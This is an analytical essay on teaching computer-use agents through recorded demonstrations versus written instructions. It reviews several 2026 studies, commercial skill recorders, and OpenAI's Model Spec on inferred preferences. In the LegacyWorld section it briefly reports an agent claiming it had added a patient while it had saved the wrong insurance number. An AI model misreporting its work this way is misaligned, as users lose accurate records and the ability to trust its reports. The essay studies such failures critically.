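| Capture | The recorder misses a dragged file | The draft has no step for attaching the receipt |
| Identifying the click | The model confuses two similar icons | A plausible but wrong description |
| Grouping steps | The model removes a look at last month's claim as irrelevant | Nothing, until she claims for a ticket twice |
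| Choosing parameters | The draft treats October's amount as fixed | $86.40 on a claim for $52.00 |
| Checking the result | The portal confirms a claim with the wrong approver | "Submitted" |
| A later run | The agent uses an old value despite a new instruction | A complete form with one wrong entry |

Xiao and colleagues' expert saw the old-value error during trials. It can happen even if the employee has marked the amount as a parameter and supplied the right figure, because October's number is still in the model's context window. Removing old values from the skill file would reduce the risk, but OmegaUse-SOP can't remove them all because it gives the model the original event at each step.

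The agent could also check the form against the receipt instead of the screen from October. That would catch a wrong date or amount, but not a wrong approver, because the receipt doesn't name her project lead.

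## What the experiments show

The solar-power test couldn't separate the value of a recording from the value of detailed directions. To do that, an experiment has to vary the information the agent receives independently of the format it comes in.

### Missing information and its format

Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 tasks in Google Slides. They described 43 of the tasks vaguely ("add a Q&A slide at the end") and 42 precisely, and prepared a demonstration of each. The model attempted every task with the description alone, and with the demonstration written out in four ways.

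One task was to make a title bold and change its size to 36 points, which took seven clicks and keystrokes. The plainest version of the demonstration, a flat action log, lists all seven in order. A grouped version puts them under three headings: "Select title element", "Apply bold formatting" and "Set font size". A simple program adds the headings, mainly at points where the user moved to another part of the screen or switched from navigating to typing.

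Each task ran three times in each condition, for a total of 1,275 runs, and counted as passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. In these results for the vague tasks, "gained" means the agent failed the task without a demonstration and passed it with one, and "lost" means the reverse.

| What the agent received | Vague tasks passed | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 33 of 43 (76.7%) | – | – |
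| Flat action log | 37 (86.0%) | 6 | 2 |
| Flat log with a type label on each step | 37 (86.0%) | 6 | 2 |
| Steps grouped under named subgoals | 39 (90.7%) | 6 | 0 |
| Groups plus parameters and the expected state before and after each | 39 (90.7%) | 6 | 0 |

All four versions turned the same six tasks from failures into successes. One task was to add contact information to a slide whose layout had no box for body text. Without a demonstration, the agent usually tried to write into the missing box. The demonstration included inserting a text box first.

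If demonstrations made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of six out of six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. A split of six to two or wider would have a probability of 0.289, so it could easily be chance. So only the grouped versions were significantly better than no demonstration.

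These results don't establish that grouping is better than a flat log, although the paper's subtitle is "Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs". Grouping did better on only two of the vague tasks, and if chance decided each one, the same format would win both half the time. In one of the two, which required making a title and subtitle consistent, the agent succeeded every time without a demonstration and failed every time with the flat log, which mixed steps for the title with steps for the subtitle. Grouping is still a sensible default, since a program can do it automatically and it did no worse than the flat log on any of the vague tasks.

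On the precise tasks, the pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in all five conditions, but demonstrations taught the agent three tasks that it usually failed without them. On two others, it passed every run without a demonstration and failed every run with one. The demonstrations for those two contained colours or coordinates that didn't match the task, and telling such parameters from fixed values is an old problem.

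On average, demonstrations helped only when the task description left something out. If seeing a task performed conveyed something that words can't, demonstrations should have helped with the precisely described tasks too. Claude also received every demonstration as text, so somebody could have typed the information that rescued those six tasks. For the contact details, "insert a text box first" might have been enough. Xing and colleagues didn't test this directly, because the vague and the precise descriptions belonged to different tasks. A cleaner experiment would test the same task with a vague description, a precise one, and a vague one plus a demonstration.

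By this reasoning, a recording should help the employee a lot if she types "File my October expense claim" and very little if she types all six values. But the agent in the experiment mainly lacked knowledge of Google Slides, which a newer model may well have, whereas no model will have been trained on details such as cost centre 4120. The study also can't show whether an agent learns one person's taste from a demonstration, because the automatic check accepted any reasonable change when the request was to make a slide look professional.

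### Demonstrating, prompting and building by hand

Li and colleagues tested ALLOY, their tool for learning web tasks, with 12 users to find out whether people get better results by demonstrating. ALLOY records what a person does in the browser and draws the workflow as a diagram of subtasks. Each subtask has its own agent with written directions, and the user can edit the diagram and the directions.

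The participants were 20 to 24 years old, and 11 of them had used web agents before. Each did three tasks in an hour-long session, using a different method for each. They demonstrated one task in ALLOY, typed a prompt to a single agent for another, and built the workflow for the third by hand in ALLOY's editor. Four people tried each combination of task and method. The table shows how many were satisfied with the first result.

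| Task | Demonstration | Prompt | Workflow built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (easy) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Weekend trip (medium) | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| News on visa rules (hard) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| **All tasks** | **9 of 12** | **7 of 12** | **10 of 12** |

These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that demonstration "outperformed prompt-based agents and manual workflows in capturing user intent". Workflows built by hand did slightly better than demonstrated ones. Demonstration beat prompting overall only because of the easy task. On the two harder tasks, prompts satisfied six people out of eight and demonstrations five. None of these differences means much with so few people. If demonstration and prompting were equally good, a gap at least as large as the overall nine to seven would still appear about two times in three.

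The paper also reports, based on interviews with participants, that prompts were competitive on the easy task and that the advantages of demonstration emerged as tasks became more complex. Several participants found a prompt more straightforward for social media posts, and one thought it suited a brain in "lazy mode". But prompts gave an unsatisfactory first result more often on this task than on any other.

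The ratings are better evidence for ALLOY. On the two harder tasks, people rated their overall experience 6.1 out of 7 with demonstration and 4.0 with prompting. Demonstration also scored higher for ease of setting up the task (6.4 against 4.5) and perceived success (6.1 against 4.6), and lower for cognitive demand (1.8 against 3.5). These four differences were statistically significant, but those in mental demand, time pressure, workload and stress were not. Each comparison had only eight people per method, and the paper mentions no correction for testing so many measures. It reports no significant advantage for demonstration over workflows built by hand, which people rated 5.6 for ease.

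There is some evidence that people find it easier to demonstrate a harder task than to write a prompt for it, but hardly any that demonstrating produces better results. The ratings may also partly reflect a difference between the systems, because ALLOY divided the work among several agents and the prompting condition used one.

All 12 participants also adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task, such as a trip to a different city, by typing an instruction, and none needed more than two attempts. The study had no comparison group, so a new prompt for the second task might have worked equally well.

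ALLOY updated its diagram in a side panel while people worked, but only two of the 12 later said they had noticed it changing. People concentrating on a task probably won't also check what software is learning from it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recorders prompt users for a review afterwards, which seems better.

### Skills from 350 demonstrations

Larger experiments can use a program to check the agent's work instead of asking people whether they are satisfied. *Work2Skill* did this with 350 human demonstrations, which total about eight and a half hours. Sixty-four covered personal and office tasks from the MyPCBench benchmark, such as booking a flight, and 286 covered tasks from OSWorld.

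The recorder runs on a Mac and saves screen video, still images taken around important actions, and mouse and keyboard events. Where it can, it also saves the names that applications attach to their buttons and boxes. It puts all this on one timeline, which links a click at a given point on the screen to an image of that moment and to a name such as "Calendar". A model reads the task description, looks up the evidence it needs and drafts a SKILL.md file. If it finds a gap while drafting, it can go back to the recording. It doesn't test the skill before finishing.

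Four models then attempted the tasks without a skill, with the new skills, and with directions that two other methods produced from the same demonstrations. One method, ShowUI-Aloha, describes the recorded actions step by step, and the other, Demo2Tutorial, writes a tutorial. The scores below are averages out of 100 and include partial credit.

| Tasks | Model | No skill | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial | Work2Skill |
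|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPCBench | GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 85.3 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 86.2 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | 38.4 | 37.7 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 34.1 |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.5 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 80.3 | 82.0 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B | 32.5 | 31.1 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 27.5 | 24.8 | 26.5 | 33.4 |

The Work2Skill files raised the score in all eight comparisons, by 3.1 to 10.5 points. The two rival methods produced lower scores than no skill in eight of 16 comparisons, six of which involved ShowUI-Aloha's step-by-step list. These drops were small, 2.7 points at most, so some may be due to chance, but they still suggest that a good demonstration helps little if the directions drawn from it are poor. This wasn't a fair test of the two rivals as products, because the researchers cut their output down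 to plain text.

The benefit also depends on how much room the agent has to improve. On MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 earned full marks on 15 of the 64 tasks without skills and 31 with them. On OSWorld, where Opus 4.8 already had full marks on 78% of the tasks, skills added four tasks out of 286.

One task was to book a restaurant table for ten, look at three alternatives, mark two as favourites and only then confirm the booking. With either rival's directions, GPT-5.5 booked the table but left much of the other work undone, and scored 55. With the Work2Skill file, it scored 100. The file included a warning that the date and party size might reset between searches, and an instruction to leave the confirmation until last.

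The researchers also tested giving less evidence to the model that writes the skill. Removing the still images, the names of the controls or the keyboard log lowered GPT-5.5's score on MyPCBench by 5.0 to 10.6 points. The test of the keyboard log also removed labels from the images, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the log. Without the images, GPT-5.5 scored 74.6, about the same as with no skill. A written list of actions that included the names of the controls was more useful than video alone. These results come from one model and 64 tasks, but they give a reason to prefer a recorder that captures more than the screen.

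**Skills also transferred between models.** Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest of the four, scored 36.7 with skills written by GPT-5.5 and 34.1 with its own. The small model's skills raised GPT-5.5's average score by only 1.1 points, but increased its share of tasks with full marks from 23% to 39%. It may therefore be worth having a strong model write a skill even if a cheaper one will use it.

Ordinary recordings will often be messier than the ones in this study, because the researchers discarded demonstrations that left out important steps or ended in the wrong state. Nobody will screen the recording an employee makes while filing a claim. The researchers also did not compare the skills with directions written by a person.

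### From one task to the next

The results in the table are for the same tasks people had demonstrated. The employee doesn't need October's claim filed again, so results on changed tasks matter more to her.

*Work2Skill* tested whether skills can be reused by making a variant of each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks. For example, an evening flight to New York with a seat on the left became a morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. The unchanged skills raised the four models' scores by 3.9 to 8.6 points, not much less than the 4.7 to 10.5 points on the original tasks. This is good evidence that a model can separate parameters from fixed values well enough for a skill to be reusable. However, the request stated the new values, and the applications stayed the same.

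The evidence on longer tasks is less settled. In *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's Hy Frontier Team tested its own agent on 33 office tasks that each involved three to five applications. A demonstration of the same task, supplied by a stronger agent rather than a person, raised the rate of complete success from 17.2% to 35.4%. With a demonstration, the agent took an average of 216 steps instead of 173, largely because without one it often stopped before finishing the work.

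The team also chose 30 OSWorld tasks that its agent had failed but a stronger agent could do. Demonstrations raised the average score on these tasks from 40.3 to 65.8, although the agent did worse with a demonstration on four of them. Tasks chosen this way leave more room for improvement than a typical set would.

For a harder test, the team collected 45 human demonstrations of tasks related to, but different from, the target task, but has reported only a pilot on ten of them. The demonstrations helped overall after the researchers repeated the relevant part to match the number of items in the new task, but the results weren't stable enough to be a main finding. An employee who records a claim with one receipt and later has to submit three would face a similar mismatch.

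### Written directions against recorded ones

Of these experiments, only ALLOY's compares a recording with a good set of written directions, in the form of workflows that users built by hand. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) also makes this comparison, using 28 tasks in Windows programs, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records or setting up payroll.

For each task, the researchers wrote step-by-step directions, with advice where possible from people who knew the software. They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro write directions from one screen recording of an expert doing the task, and used the result unedited. Six agents tried both versions, with the same goal and input values. A program then checked whether each agent had completed the task and whether it had left any errors behind.

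| Agent | Completed correctly: written | Completed correctly: recorded | Left something wrong: written | Left something wrong: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 of 28 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four agents that completed a reasonable number of tasks did five to eight more with the written directions than with the recorded version. They did no more damage with the recording, however. In the additional failures, the agent gave up or ran out of time and left the records unchanged.

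Harmful failures can be hard to spot. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a patient and returned a plausible record, but it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

This comparison favoured written directions in several ways. The recordings contained only the screen image, with mouse clicks highlighted, and *Work2Skill* found video alone to be weak evidence. The agents also received Gemini's drafts uncorrected, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic expect the user to review a draft. Reintjes and colleagues ran each task once per agent and version, and they didn't equalise the time spent on the two sets of directions. They turned to recordings because writing detailed directions for every customer's workflow takes too much work.

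The experiment shows that careful written directions can be better than an unedited draft from a recording. It doesn't show which method works better when an ordinary user has the same amount of time for either. To find out, researchers could give one group of employees 20 minutes to write directions for their own expense claims and another group 20 minutes to record a claim and correct the draft, then run both sets of directions on the next six months of claims. A third group could narrate while recording. ALLOY's study is the closest so far, since each task took people roughly 10 to 15 minutes, but it doesn't report the time for each method separately.

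### What commercial recorders pick up

OpenAI's and Anthropic's products have had little testing of this kind. In *ShowTellArena*, Garg, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead showed three products a narrated demonstration of a business task and then quizzed each one about it. The products were Codex with Record & Replay, Claude's teaching feature and Brackett, which the researchers develop.

In one task, the demonstrator sorts requests to return goods. A return qualifies within 30 days of delivery, and the person handling it may approve refunds of up to £50. Larger refunds go to the finance department, but damaged items are exempt from both rules. The quiz includes cases at the limits, such as a refund of exactly £50, and cases covered by the exception, such as a £74 item that arrived cracked more than 30 days ago. An agent that had only memorised the demonstrator's clicks would have trouble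 with these cases.

On the 28 tasks that all three products attempted, Brackett scored 83.8%, Codex 55.4% and Claude 16.7%. Claude's score is a misleading measure of understanding because only 12 of its 56 attempts reached a graded quiz, and the other 44 counted as zero. Claude averaged about 78% on the 12 graded attempts. Those tasks may have been easier, but most of the shortfall came from attempts that produced no quiz score.

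The ranking is weak evidence. The researchers selected which attempts to include, used different rules for different products, and didn't record which model Codex was running. They acknowledge these problems and describe the results as exploratory. No product took the quiz without first seeing the demonstration, so some answers may have come from general business knowledge. A product that can explain a refund rule may also fail to apply it when processing a refund.

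The demonstrations all included narration, so the quiz can't show how much the speech contributed. There is some evidence from tutorial videos. *Video-as-Experience* (2026) reports that agents did 6 and 5 percentage points better on two sets of computer tasks when their directions drew on a video's sound as well as its pictures. But people who make tutorials intend to explain things, so a user's narration of her own recording would probably add less.

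### After an update, and after six months

Most of these experiments run the agent on the same version of the software that the demonstrator used. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% still had exactly the same steps. In the others, an update had added or removed a step, moved the starting point, renamed a button or introduced a distraction.

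They then gave three models the correct steps from the older versions. The models did noticeably worse on the newer versions. The comparison doesn't show whether outdated steps are worse than none. The steps were also for particular screens, whereas a skill file can be more general.

Han and colleagues trained an agent to decide whether to follow saved steps, use part of them or ignore them. For the training, they damaged correct procedures, for example by deleting a step or adding an irrelevant one. They report that the agent became better at rejecting wrong steps while still using correct ones. An employee can't train her agent this way, but she could add an instruction to her skill file to stop and ask if the portal looks different.

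None of these experiments tested a policy change, which, unlike an app update, may not be visible on the screen. For example, if the finance department lowers the limit for travel approval from $200 to $100, the form may look the same, and neither the agent nor the old recording would show that the skill was out of date.

None of these experiments followed users for longer than a single session, so they can't show how often people correct their recorded skills, whether they keep checking the results, or whether the skills save more time than they take to maintain. The best evidence on regular use at work is still the modest uptake of CoScripter, IBM's old browser recorder.

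## In which senses natural language remains the main interface

Most of these experiments treat a demonstration and a written description as alternatives, but the products combine them. The employee types a sentence about her goal, talks while she records her October claim, saves a page of text and types a request in November. Whether language is still her main interface is a separate question for each of these four steps.

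| | Taught by instruction | Taught by demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| How does the user first convey the task? | In words, typed or spoken | By performing it, usually with some words before or during the recording |
| In what form does the software keep the procedure? | It keeps nothing beyond the conversation, unless somebody saves a standing instruction or a skill file | As a skill file in prose; some research systems also keep the recorded steps |
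| What starts a run? | The request itself | A typed request, a slash command or a choice from a library |
| How does the user correct errors? | In words | In words, or with another recording |

A demonstration can convey the cost centre and the approver without words. But few users will give a demonstration without using any language, since OpenAI's recorder starts from a typed prompt and Anthropic's keeps the microphone on unless the user mutes it.

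Both companies then keep the procedure as prose, whereas Tencent's agent, *UI-Mate*, stores it partly as text and partly as a log of actions. In its recording feature, a model describes each recorded action and groups the actions into named subtasks. During a run, the agent also receives the recorded steps of the subtask it has reached.

A user can start a run with very few words. In Codex, according to Vaughan, she can type a dollar sign and a skill's name, or describe what she wants and let the model pick a fitting skill. Claude users can type a slash and the skill's name, while UI-Mate users attach a saved workflow to the task. Typing a slash command is more like pressing a button than writing a sentence, but the employee still has to tell the agent what is new in November, such as which receipt to use.

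Corrections rely on language most heavily. Artificial Corner's *Before You Create a Claude Skill, Read This*, a newsletter guide to Anthropic's recorder, describes how one skill was corrected. The author, who films gym exercises, recorded how to rename the video files by exercise, weight and number of repetitions. The first version of the skill mishandled exercises with a bar, which weighs 20 kg but has no number visible in the video, and pull-ups, which involve no weight. The author typed corrections until a run succeeded, then asked Claude to list the lessons and feedback from the run and add both to the skill. Without this step, the corrections would have been lost with the conversation. Recording the task again would not have helped with the bar, because its weight would still not have been visible.

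Language is still the main way to store and correct the procedure for a recorded task, and usually to start it. Demonstration is mainly an alternative to language for initially conveying the task.

### The replacement view

In July 2026, Vaughan argued that demonstration is replacing prompting as the main way to create skills. That is a narrower claim than saying people will stop writing to agents. He thinks demonstration works better for tasks that cross several applications, for steps that are hard to put into words, and for business analysts and others who have never learned to write prompts. It also suits work full of menus, since clicking "the third dropdown in the second panel" is easier than describing it. Users then put their effort into reviewing skills instead of writing them, and knowing what to demonstrate becomes the scarce ability.

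He offers little evidence that people are switching. He counts the products that can read skill files, not the people who record them. The success rate of 80% to 90% that he attributes to early adopters comes from one YouTube video. Neither OpenAI's guide to its recorder nor Artificial Corner gives usage figures.

Li and colleagues' count of about 2 million skills is the closest thing to usage data. It predates both companies' desktop recorders, so most of those skills probably began as text. The count also doesn't measure how often people use the skills. Testing Vaughan's claim would require the companies to publish what share of new skills start as recordings and how many of those skills are still in use after a few months. Figures on how often users start a run by typing, by voice or with a slash command would help answer the third question in the table.

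The best objection comes from Vaughan's own list of cases in which writing is better, which includes conditional logic and procedures with parameters. Most office tasks have both. His sample skill for expense reports accepts between one and 20 receipt photos and has the agent repeat four steps for each. A recording with two receipts might show the repetition, but probably not the limit of 20.

Artificial Corner also warns that the way a person does a task may be a workaround. Someone may copy data between four browser tabs only because she knows no quicker method. If she records this, the agent learns her workaround, whereas in a conversation the model might have suggested a short script to replace 50 clicks.

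Recorded skills may also supplement written ones more than they replace them. The gym videos had been on the author's list since March because the job didn't seem important enough to justify typing out the rules. The recorder produced a skill that nobody would otherwise have written, at least for a while.

### Recording as a way of producing text

The opposing view is that demonstration is a new way to write instructions. The user narrates the recording, a model turns it into written instructions, and the user invokes and edits them in words. Artificial Corner roughly agrees, arguing that recording "isn't replacing" the older method of working through a task in chat, because both produce a skill. Vaughan concedes that the system "still produces a prompt", so the two sides disagree less than his title suggests.

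Experiments offer some support for the view that natural language remains the main interface. Reintjes and colleagues compared written directions with directions drawn from a recording. The recording supplied only the steps, while the input values and an example of the expected response came from text the researchers had prepared for both versions. They describe recordings as "workflow-capture aids". Xing and colleagues found that demonstrations helped on average only when the written request was vague, which suggests that the demonstrations supplied information the request had left out.

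But a file's format doesn't determine which interface a person is using. A computer may print a letter by sending the printer a program in PostScript, which is text, yet nobody would call PostScript the user's interface to the printer. Similarly, the employee could record her claim in silence, save the skill without expanding the card, and start each run with a slash command and an attached receipt. One model would have written a page of directions for another to follow, but she wouldn't have read or written a sentence.

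This seems to me the best objection to the text-production view, and it means the answer depends on the user. The text was part of the interface for the author with the gym videos, who read and corrected what Claude had learned. It is an internal format for someone who never opens the file, although that person can still read it if something goes wrong.

### Agents that infer what people want

A third view is that agents will need less teaching of either kind, because they will work out people's preferences from context, memory or everyday activity. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, present Coco, a desktop agent that watches a user's screen and learns when to offer help. She doesn't record a lesson for it. Coco works like this:

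1. A model called the Observer receives recent screenshots and notes from earlier. It writes down what the user is doing, what she probably wants to achieve, and whether to offer help and why.
2. The software saves these notes. From time to time, the model draws general conclusions about the user and links each one to the notes that support it.
3. If the Observer decides to offer help, a second agent receives the relevant notes and can search for more.
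4. The user's reaction becomes feedback. Engaging with the offer counts in its favour and rejecting it counts against. The model also looks back for opportunities it missed, such as times when she kept repeating an operation or went on to ask an AI for help.
5. While the computer is idle, the software uses this feedback to adjust the Observer, either by training a small set of additional weights or by revising a list of rules in its prompt.

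In a week-long study with ten people, Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if an agent offers help at most of the moments when it is welcome and seldom at other times. In a larger test, a model simulated four kinds of user, from one who wanted as much automation as possible to one who wanted help only when stuck. The adjustments raised the scores of three models in this test from 0.12–0.19 to 0.35–0.48.

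These are big improvements, but they concern *when* to help. An agent could offer to file the expense claim at the right moment and still send it to the wrong approver. *ProAgentBench* (2026), another test of agents that watch the screen, separates the decision to offer help from the help itself. It also distinguishes needless offers, which interrupt the user, from missed ones, which leave her without assistance.

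Agents like Coco would change the answers to two of the four questions, because the user no longer has to convey the task and the agent can start the process by making an offer. Language is still involved, however. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from a series of screenshots what someone wants, and represents each prediction as a written instruction or structured command, such as one to book a table for two at 7 pm. Coco's notes are text too. But when the software trains the Observer's weights, the user can no longer read or edit some of what the Observer has learned.

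An agent that watches for months could also notice steps that are missing from a single recording, such as the employee checking her bank statement, if she does it on the same computer. It would still have trouble telling her habits from her rules.

### Do stronger models gain less from skills?

If better models can work out more for themselves, skill files should help them less. The evidence is mixed.

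In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) tested 500 published skills on about 1,000 tasks, using 19 combinations of agent and model. The skills raised scores by 5.5 to 22 points. Smaller models gained relatively more, but stronger models generally followed the skills better. Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 for following the skills' instructions, while several cheaper models scored between 57 and 60.

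The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. Agents generated the tasks from the skills' contents, and part of each score was for following preferences in the skill, such as using a particular command. An agent without the skill file would often have had to guess these preferences, so the scoring partly favored agents that had it.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports the opposite pattern under strict scoring, where an agent must meet every requirement of a task. The better a model did without skills, the more it gained from them, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97. Under loose scoring, which gives partial credit, every model gained between 5.1% and 7.4%. *SkillForgeBench* concludes that stronger models are better at using the guidance to complete the whole task.

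That may be right, but arithmetic could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a skill makes any model 7 percentage points more likely to meet each one:

| | Meets each requirement | Meets all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no skill | 50% | 0.1% |
| Weaker model, with skill | 57% | 0.4% |
| Stronger model, no skill | 90% | 34.9% |
| Stronger model, with skill | 97% | 73.7% |

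Both models gain the same amount under loose scoring, but under strict scoring the stronger model gains almost 39 points and the weaker one gains 0.3. The strict score is often what matters to users, because an expense claim with one wrong entry has to be redone.

The results from *Work2Skill* don't settle the question either. Opus 4.8 had the highest scores without skills and gained the least from them on both sets of tasks, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest scores and gained the most.

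Memory might also replace some skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) is designed to test, with several models in four harnesses, whether a skill still helps an agent that remembers a successful attempt at the task, and whether memory alone would do as well. It presents both as open questions, and so far has only four tasks, from materials science and biology. If memory were enough, the employee could guide her agent through one claim and would not need to save a skill.

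The kind of knowledge in a skill probably matters more than the average gain. As models improve, they will need fewer instructions for general tasks such as making a pivot table, but they will still need as many local facts, such as cost centre 4120.

### What standing does a demonstration have?

Even if an agent can guess what someone wants, it may not be entitled to act on the guess. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), conversations,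 memories and other context also count as evidence.

The Spec also contains what is probably the best objection to the inference view. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides" what someone really wants and substitutes its own judgement. A model may help a user think about what she would want on reflection, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision she has already made.

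Several more specific rules bear on demonstrations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German account of the update, describes them as follows:

- Preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. (OpenAI's own instructions rank highest, then those of developers, then those of users.)
- A request made in one situation doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
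- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically, for example, should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

These are aims, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

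A demonstration could easily be a difficult case. By these rules, a raw recording seems to be evidence of what the user wants, and should give way to anything she has explicitly told the agent. By choosing to record a skill, she indicates that she wants the agent to repeat the task, but not that every value in the recording should stay the same.

Converting the recording into text makes it less clear how much authority it has. Suppose the employee has a standing instruction, "Charge my travel to cost centre 4120 unless I say otherwise", but she records a claim for a client visit, which she charges to 4385. The model writes "Choose cost centre 4385" in the skill file. In November, she asks the agent to file an ordinary travel claim.

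The agent should use 4120 because she stated that rule herself, whereas a model inferred the one about 4385 from a click. But both rules appear in the agent's context window as commands, and the wrong one is in the file written specifically for expense claims. There would be more reason to treat that line as her instruction if she had read the draft and approved it. If she saved the file unread, there seems little reason to give the model's guess more authority because the model wrote it down.

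Software could keep track of which instructions a user stated and which a model inferred from her recording. *UI-Mate* already stores a user's manual edits separately from the model's descriptions, so that neither overwrites the other. A skill file could go further and label each line as stated or inferred. The agent could then follow the stated rule when the two conflict, and check with the user before relying on an inferred line for anything with serious consequences.

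## What users need to be able to do

The employee's approval of a drafted skill means little if she can't tell whether each line is correct. Judging a draft is one of several abilities these tools require, and most of them matter whether she writes instructions or records a demonstration.

### From choosing a task to updating the skill

| Competence | If she writes the directions | If she records the task | A failure without it |
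|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a stable task with a clear test of success | Needed | Needed, and she must already know how to do the task | She takes "Submitted" as success and learns weeks later that the claim went to the wrong person |
| Performing it cleanly | Not needed | Needed | She tidies her inbox before she stops recording, and the skill archives every email with a receipt |
| Saying why she makes a choice | In writing | Aloud, as she works | She selects "paid by employee" because she used her own card, and the agent selects it for a ticket on the company's card |
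| Naming what varies | In each step | Before recording, or in the draft | The skill looks for an email from the train company and can't find her hotel bill |
| Reading the skill | She reads her own words | She reads a model's words | She overlooks that the last step submits the claim without showing it to her |
| Testing it on a changed case | Needed | Needed | The skill handles another train ticket, but charges her first client visit to 4120 |
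| Revising it | She edits the text | She edits the text or records again | The finance department closes cost centre 4120 in January, and the agent picks 4121 |

A user who records a demonstration doesn't have to write out the steps, but she has to perform them cleanly and then check a description of them that she didn't write. The rest of the work is much the same as when she writes the instructions herself.

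OpenAI advises users to pick a workflow they already know how to complete, with stable steps and clear success criteria. Success criteria are harder to define than they sound. An expense claim succeeds when the money arrives, but that takes weeks, so the employee needs something the agent can check on the day, such as a claim number, her project lead's name in the approver box and a total that matches the receipt. Artificial Corner's rule of thumb for choosing between instruction and demonstration is to imagine explaining the task to a coworker over the phone, and to record it if you would end up saying that it's easier to show. This identifies tasks that are hard to describe, but some of those will also lack the stable steps that OpenAI recommends.

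Artificial Corner warns that mistakes and false starts may confuse Claude, so a careful user might rehearse. But when she performs for a recorder, she may skip small checks she makes on an ordinary day, such as looking at last month's claim.

The hard part of explaining a choice is for the user to notice that she made one. She could make a habit of speaking up whenever she changes a value the portal suggested or passes over an option someone else might pick.

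To test a skill, Anthropic suggests trying several prompts and checking that Claude loads it. This tests the description more than the steps. To test the steps, she needs claims that differ from October's in ways that affect how she files them. Three conditions affect this: a fare over $200, a client visit and an absent project lead. They can combine in eight ways, but if they don't affect one another, four runs are enough, one for an ordinary claim and one for each condition. The agent can stop at the completed form each time, so nothing reaches the finance department.

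Few people seem to maintain their skill files well. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected recommended practices for writing skill files from 29 sources and built a program to detect departures from them. The program found at least one departure in over 99% of the real skill files it checked, and these departures rarely disappeared in later versions. This suggests that people who revise a skill seldom fix its existing problems, although a file can depart from a recommendation and still work.

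### Does recording help people who can't write good prompts?

Xing and colleagues make the usual case for demonstration, that users don't need to know how to program or how to put precise specifications into words. Some people who tried the browser tool ALLOY agreed. One told Li and colleagues that there was "almost nothing new to learn". Another started with only a rough sense of the task and still completed a demonstration.

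A user who writes poor prompts can record the task instead, but she still ends up with a written procedure and has to decide whether it is right. How serious this problem is depends on why her prompts are poor. If she knows what she wants but struggles to put it into words, a recording helps a great deal. But she may never have thought about what should happen when a fare is over $200. A recording of an $86.40 expense claim won't make her think of it, and neither will a fluent draft of the procedure that doesn't mention it.

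### How well people find errors

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the most relevant study of this problem. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. A model had analysed 27 weeks of sales data for a hypothetical television company. For each of eight tasks, participants read a plain-language account of the model's method and results and listed its shortcomings. The researchers had checked these accounts against the code.

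The conditions favoured careful reading. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, the participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the model was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed that, although marketers know that holidays affect sales.

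People were also better at spotting errors than omissions. When the model had to add factors that might help predict sales, nobody named any it had left out. The employee could easily overlook the missing rule about travel approvals too.

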